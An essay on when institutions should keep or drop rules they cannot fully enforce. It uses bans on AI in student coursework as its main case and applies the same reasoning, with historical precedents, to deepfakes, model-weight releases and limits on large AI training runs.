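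In *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin*, Fuller (1965) worried about the power that officials gain when a rule goes unenforced. He took an example from the sociologist Peter Blau's study of a US federal agency. A notice in the washroom told staff to use only one paper towel. People ignored it, including senior officials, and nobody seemed to enforce it. Then an agent who had quarrelled with superiors took a second towel in front of an official and received a reprimand.

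A complete ban on AI in coursework would create the same opportunity. Nearly all UK students use AI for assessed work, so a lecturer could find grounds for a case against almost any of them, and might choose one who had complained about a mark.

Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) traces some unequal enforcement to the way lawmakers draft rules. Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from ruining themselves by gambling, but cannot find words that separate this from a harmless card game. It may ban all gambling and rely on prosecutors to leave the card players alone. Fuller warned that this "selective enforcement" has dangerous consequences. A university does much the same if it bans every use of AI because it cannot define where editing ends and drafting begins. Lecturers then have to decide which uses matter.

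An institution can reduce the danger without lifting its ban by announcing which violations it will pursue and giving accused people a proper appeal. Chopra's *Lon Fuller On The Inability Of The Judiciary To Police The Police* quotes Fuller's observation that Americans rely chiefly on courts to keep the law as administered in line with the law as declared. But a court can act only when someone sues, and most students won't sue as the Adelphi student did.

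The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a deeper objection. According to Harmon, he considered Fuller's principles merely rules of efficiency. Hart argued that even a poisoner could follow principles like these, and nobody would call them a morality. If he was right, an unenforced ban works badly but does not wrong anyone.

Fuller replied that most people feel they ought to obey the law, and that lawmakers can exploit this. He described merchants who campaign for a law against price cutting without wanting anyone to enforce it. They want to keep giving discounts to their friends and best customers, but expect the law to hold back competition in general. A university would exploit its students in a similar way if it kept a ban to reassure employers, knowing that it couldn't enforce it. Fuller's reply is convincing for that university, but less so for one still trying to make its ban work.

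### Who loses when others cheat

Fuller's book also helps explain why honest students may come to resent a ban. He thought duties to other people depend on reciprocity. Citizens have a duty to vote, for instance, but an appeal to that duty loses its force once they know nobody is likely to count their ballots. A student who writes without AI gives up an advantage so that grades will be fair, and this achieves little if half the class uses a chatbot anyway.

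Suppose marks in a class of 200 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and half the students secretly gain 5 marks from a chatbot. An honest student who would have ranked 100th falls to about 119th.

Lifting the ban helps this student only if they want to use AI. A student who prefers to learn to write without it would still rank about 119th, and would fall to about 138th if everyone else started using a chatbot. Supervised exams help such a student more than lifting the ban does, because they remove the advantage of using AI.

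False accusations are another reason to give up a ban, since an institution under pressure to enforce it may act on weak evidence. The institution can instead keep the ban and require better evidence, as Washington State University did. But a stricter standard of evidence also lets more cheats escape, which is more unfair to students who follow the rules. A university that can't find evidence good enough to both protect innocent students and catch cheats has a strong reason to drop its ban on AI in unsupervised work.

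### What people do when nobody is watching

Economists have measured how many people obey an unenforced rule that costs them money. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic version, each participant moved a circle across a screen while their payment of 20 units shrank by one unit a second. The stated rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost over half the money, and jumping the light harmed nobody and carried no penalty, but between 55% and 70% of people still waited.

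This is good evidence that an unenforced ban can restrain people, but it also supports the fear that violations spread. On a second attempt, 77% of people who were alone waited at the light, compared with 55% of those who saw six other participants all jump it. A single violator in a larger group lowered compliance by about eight percentage points, while seeing everyone obey barely raised it. People who had seen violations were also more likely to jump the light later, once alone again. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that examples of rule-breaking led to more of it.

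In another version, jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and 61% of people waited. Adding a 10% chance of losing all their money raised this to only 62%, while a 90% chance raised it to 78%. So a detector that catches one cheat in ten might deter hardly any more students than the ban alone, and the university using it would still accuse some innocent students. A university that can't detect AI use much better than that should probably keep the ban and drop the detector.

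These experiments probably overstate how well a ban on AI essays would hold. Participants were not competing, so someone who waited did not fall behind those who didn't. They also gave up just a few seconds and a small sum of money by obeying, whereas a student who obeys a ban on AI essays has to do many hours of work.

Whether partial obedience justifies an unenforced ban depends on what the ban prevents. *A Theory of Unenforced Laws* (Miceli and Mungan, 2021) compares allowing an act, banning it with enforcement, and banning it without enforcement. If some people obey a law even when it isn't enforced, and passing a law is costly, any of the three can be best, depending on how harmful the act is and how many people obey.

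For example, suppose 1,000 people would each gain 4 units from an act that does 10 units of harm to others, and 600 of them obey an unenforced ban. The ban prevents 6,000 units of harm, and the people who obey forgo 2,400 units of gain, so it produces a net gain of 3,600 before the cost of passing it. If the act does only 3 units of harm, the same ban produces a net loss of 600. An unenforced ban on having a chatbot write a whole essay might therefore be worthwhile when one on correcting grammar is not. This calculation includes only total gains and losses, so it leaves out the unfairness to the 600 people who obey while the other 400 benefit from disobeying.

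### Bans as messages

Some legal scholars defend weakly enforced laws for what they communicate. Sunstein's *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) discusses laws that aim to change social norms by making a statement rather than by controlling behaviour directly. *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) argues that law influences people independently of the sanctions it threatens.

Richard McAdams, a law professor at Chicago, describes two ways a law can change behavior without penalties. The first is by helping people coordinate. University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* gives his example of a one-way traffic sign, which could work without any penalty because drivers want to avoid a collision and so have a reason to go the way others are going. The second is by giving people information. McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* argues that people learn from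 anti-smoking laws that lawmakers think smoking is dangerous and that the public disapproves of it, and that some people smoke less as a result.

Coordination is a poor argument for banning chatbots in essays, because a student can gain by using one whatever the rest of the class does. It is a better argument for a standard label on AI images, since companies and viewers both benefit if everyone uses the same one. The information argument applies more widely. A school ban might convince parents that chatbots are bad for young children, even if the school can't see what children do at home.

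An unenforced ban may also fail to convey disapproval. *Expressive Enforcement* argues that much of what a law communicates comes from how officials enforce it. If students see a university ignore obvious violations, they may conclude that it doesn't really object to them. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, adds that people usually respond to law as members of groups, so a student may care more about what classmates think than about the university's rules.

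*Inexpressive Law* uses a mathematical model to show that a ban or other law that conflicts with entrenched social norms can backfire, pushing people's values further from the ones it expresses. Rasmusen (2015) reviewed McAdams's book alongside a more sceptical one by Frederick Schauer and concluded that coercion seems to matter most, either directly or by supporting norms that people have internalised.

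Sunstein himself set a limit on the expressive argument. He thought lawmakers should not make a legal statement that has bad consequences, even if the statement seems reasonable or noble. By that test, if a ban on AI mainly penalises the students who obey it, a university can't justify the ban by its message alone.

### Evidence that surfaces later

A ban may become enforceable even if nobody can check compliance with it today, because an insider may talk or someone may find old records. The ban must already exist at the time of the act, since punishing people for something that was allowed when they did it would violate Fuller's principle against retroactive law. Giving up a ban therefore also gives up the chance to act on evidence that emerges later.

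This chance depends on how many people know about a violation. Suppose 20 people at a company know that it trained a forbidden model, and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within five years is 87%. If a student tells one friend about using a chatbot, the chance that the friend reveals it within five years is about 10% under the same assumptions.

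These figures could be far too high for an organisation that chooses loyal staff and punishes disclosure. Evidence that arrives late is much less useful if the damage is already permanent, although the prospect of exposure may still deter a company with a reputation to protect.

### Rules that force technology to improve

In 1970 the US Congress set emission limits that no mass-produced car could meet. Carmakers had until the 1975 model year to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90%, and until the 1976 model year to cut nitrogen oxides by the same amount. They objected that the technology wasn't ready, and regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times. But most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. The original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took full effect in the early 1980s, although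 Congress loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

The emission standards are a good precedent for demanding more than existing technology can deliver, but they differ from a ban on AI essays in two ways. Regulators could detect violations from the beginning by measuring a car's exhaust, and only the technology to comply was missing. The law also applied to the companies that could invent that technology. Students can't build a better detector, and punishing them puts little pressure on the companies whose chatbots they use.

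A rule that requires AI companies to mark their output, or chip makers to add a secure way to check a chip's location, is much more like the emission standards. Regulators can test the product and extend the deadline if the engineering takes longer than expected.

They also need to check that the product works outside the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution during it. Independent researchers had measured the exhaust on the road and found far more nitrogen oxides than in laboratory tests. A watermark or chip meter might also work only when its maker expects an inspection.

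### Four precedents

**Nuclear tests.** In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. An atmospheric test spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites and had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

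The 1963 treaty worked well where countries could check compliance. The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China, which had not signed, continued for years. But the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. Both wanted to keep developing their weapons, so the dispute over inspections probably wasn't the only reason they left underground tests out of the treaty.

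By 1996, scientists had become much better at distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. This made a wider ban practical, and a new treaty banned all nuclear tests. Its global monitoring network detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. The network was still incomplete in 2006, but it picked up North Korea's first test, which was very small. Despite better verification, the treaty has still not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

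The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

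Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Insiders did eventually provide evidence, but only 14 years after the convention entered into force, even though so many people worked on the programme.

Allowing biological weapons until inspections were possible would probably not have been better than banning them. The United States had already decided to give up its own, so the ban required little more of it, and the convention gave other countries grounds to object when evidence of Soviet violations came out. It would have been a mistake, however, to treat a Soviet signature as proof of compliance. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also cheating, so the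 lack of inspections may have helped Soviet scientists justify their violations.

In 1955 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people needed permission to tape copyrighted music at home. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, had no practical way to find out who was doing this. It wanted shops to write down who bought tape recorders, but in 1964 the court refused to require this, partly because enforcement would have intruded on private homes.

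The copyright law of 1965 allowed private copying and made the manufacturers of recorders pay a levy to copyright holders. This was a sensible retreat because one tape did little harm, money could compensate for it, and the state could collect from a few manufacturers without watching anyone at home. The levy was somewhat unfair, though, because people who never taped music paid it too through higher prices. A levy on chatbots would not solve the problem with essays, because no payment can give a student the knowledge that a degree is supposed to certify.

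The US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which foreign governments and criminals could use to keep messages secret from American intelligence. For much of the 1990s, software companies could easily export encryption products only if they used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student using a network of university computers found the right one in three and a half hours.

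The restriction did little to keep strong encryption from people abroad. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, legally exported the books and scanned them. In a 1999 survey, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States. In January 2000 the government let companies export most commercial encryption products of any strength after a technical review, and made it much easier to publish source code.

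The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption partly because enforcement had failed, but also because software companies were losing sales, online shopping needed secure connections, and people had challenged the controls in court on free-speech grounds. The retreat still looks justified, because the controls weakened the security of people who obeyed them and did little to stop anyone else. Some of that damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys that the old export rules had encouraged.

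### Five criteria

These precedents suggest five questions to ask before giving up a ban.

| Question | Favours keeping the ban | Favours giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm does one missed violation do? | It could be severe or permanent | It is small or easy to repair |
| How much harm does one false accusation do? | It leads only to another check | It leads to a lasting penalty |
| Is there another checkpoint? | Nothing else prevents the harm | Another rule can prevent or repair it |
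| Can the rule-maker reverse permission? | No | Yes |
| How fast is detection improving? | Quickly | Slowly, or evasion is improving faster |

The answers can conflict. Allowing the export of encryption software could not be undone, which would normally favour keeping the ban, but this mattered little once people abroad could get equally good products elsewhere. A ban on biological weapons was worth having even with no way to detect violations, because the harm from a violation was so great.

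A rule-maker who can check compliance at another point may be able to narrow a ban instead of abandoning it. In 1963 the test-ban negotiators kept the part of the ban that they could check by collecting debris. West Germany had no comparable way to check for home taping, so it allowed the practice and collected money from manufacturers.

The speed at which detection is improving matters because most bans, once dropped, take time to restore. If detection is improving quickly, a rule-maker could suspend enforcement for a year and then test the best tools available. Universities that dropped their bans based on 2023 detectors would have benefited from setting a date to test again.

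### Why a 10% miss rate can be acceptable or disastrous

Suppose 1,000 students submit AI-written essays and a university's checks miss 10% of them, or about 100 essays. The checks are good for this purpose because each missed essay does limited harm, and a supervised exam may still reveal what the student doesn't know.

Now suppose ten developers each start a training run that would certainly produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and inspectors again miss 10%. On average one run escapes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

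1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A single run is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the checks have reduced the probability of catastrophe only from 100% to 65%. Inspectors would have to miss no more than about 0.5% of runs to reduce it to 5%.

The errors may not be independent, because developers can copy each other's methods of hiding runs. In the extreme case, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding all ten runs and a 10% chance of finding none. The average number missed would still be one, but the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% instead of 65%. A regulator therefore needs to know whether checks tend to fail together, as well as how often they fail.

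Imperfect checks can still be very valuable when the stakes are high. If each completed run had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten unchecked runs would carry a total risk of about 9.6%. Checks that stopped nine of them would reduce the risk to about 1%. Such checks are worth keeping even though they sometimes fail, but they aren't enough on their own.

False alarms are also easier for data centre owners to disprove than for students. The owners can show inspectors what their computers are doing, but students often can't prove how they wrote an essay.

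### Applying the criteria to AI

For essays written at home, the criteria favour giving up the ban, as Sydney and Bath did, provided that students also have to pass supervised assessments. One AI-written essay does little harm, while a false finding of misconduct can do a great deal, and a university can restore its ban later.

Detectors have become good at identifying unedited chatbot text, so a university could reasonably keep a narrow ban on submitting it, as long as it interviews the student before imposing any penalty. The case for banning all AI editing is much weaker, because the harm is small and nearly everyone would break the rule. A city that controls the software on its school computers can keep a ban on young pupils using AI there, but it should treat its homework rules as advice to parents.

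Conferences and volunteer websites have more reason to keep their bans than schools do, because they can't use supervised exams instead and their penalties are usually lighter. Journals have another way to deal with invented references, because they can hold authors responsible for any error, whatever its source.

Replacing a ban with disclosure makes most sense where a missed case does little harm and people lose nothing by telling the truth.

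Bans on sexual deepfakes pass the test easily, because the harm is severe and enforcers don't depend on detectors. For other AI images, requiring companies to mark their output is easier to justify than requiring platforms to identify every unmarked fake, especially if platforms remove what they flag.

The criteria support a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model only while that model is clearly more capable than the open alternatives, because nobody can reverse a release. Once an equally capable model is available, a ban may achieve as little as the old encryption controls did.

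Imperfect checks are easiest to justify for limits on very large training runs, because a missed run could do enormous harm and a false alarm usually leads only to an inspection. As with nuclear tests, governments could begin with a limit high enough to check and lower it as detection improves. A low limit that inspectors can't check might still be better than none if the danger were great enough, but governments would have to prepare for violations, as they should have done with biological weapons.
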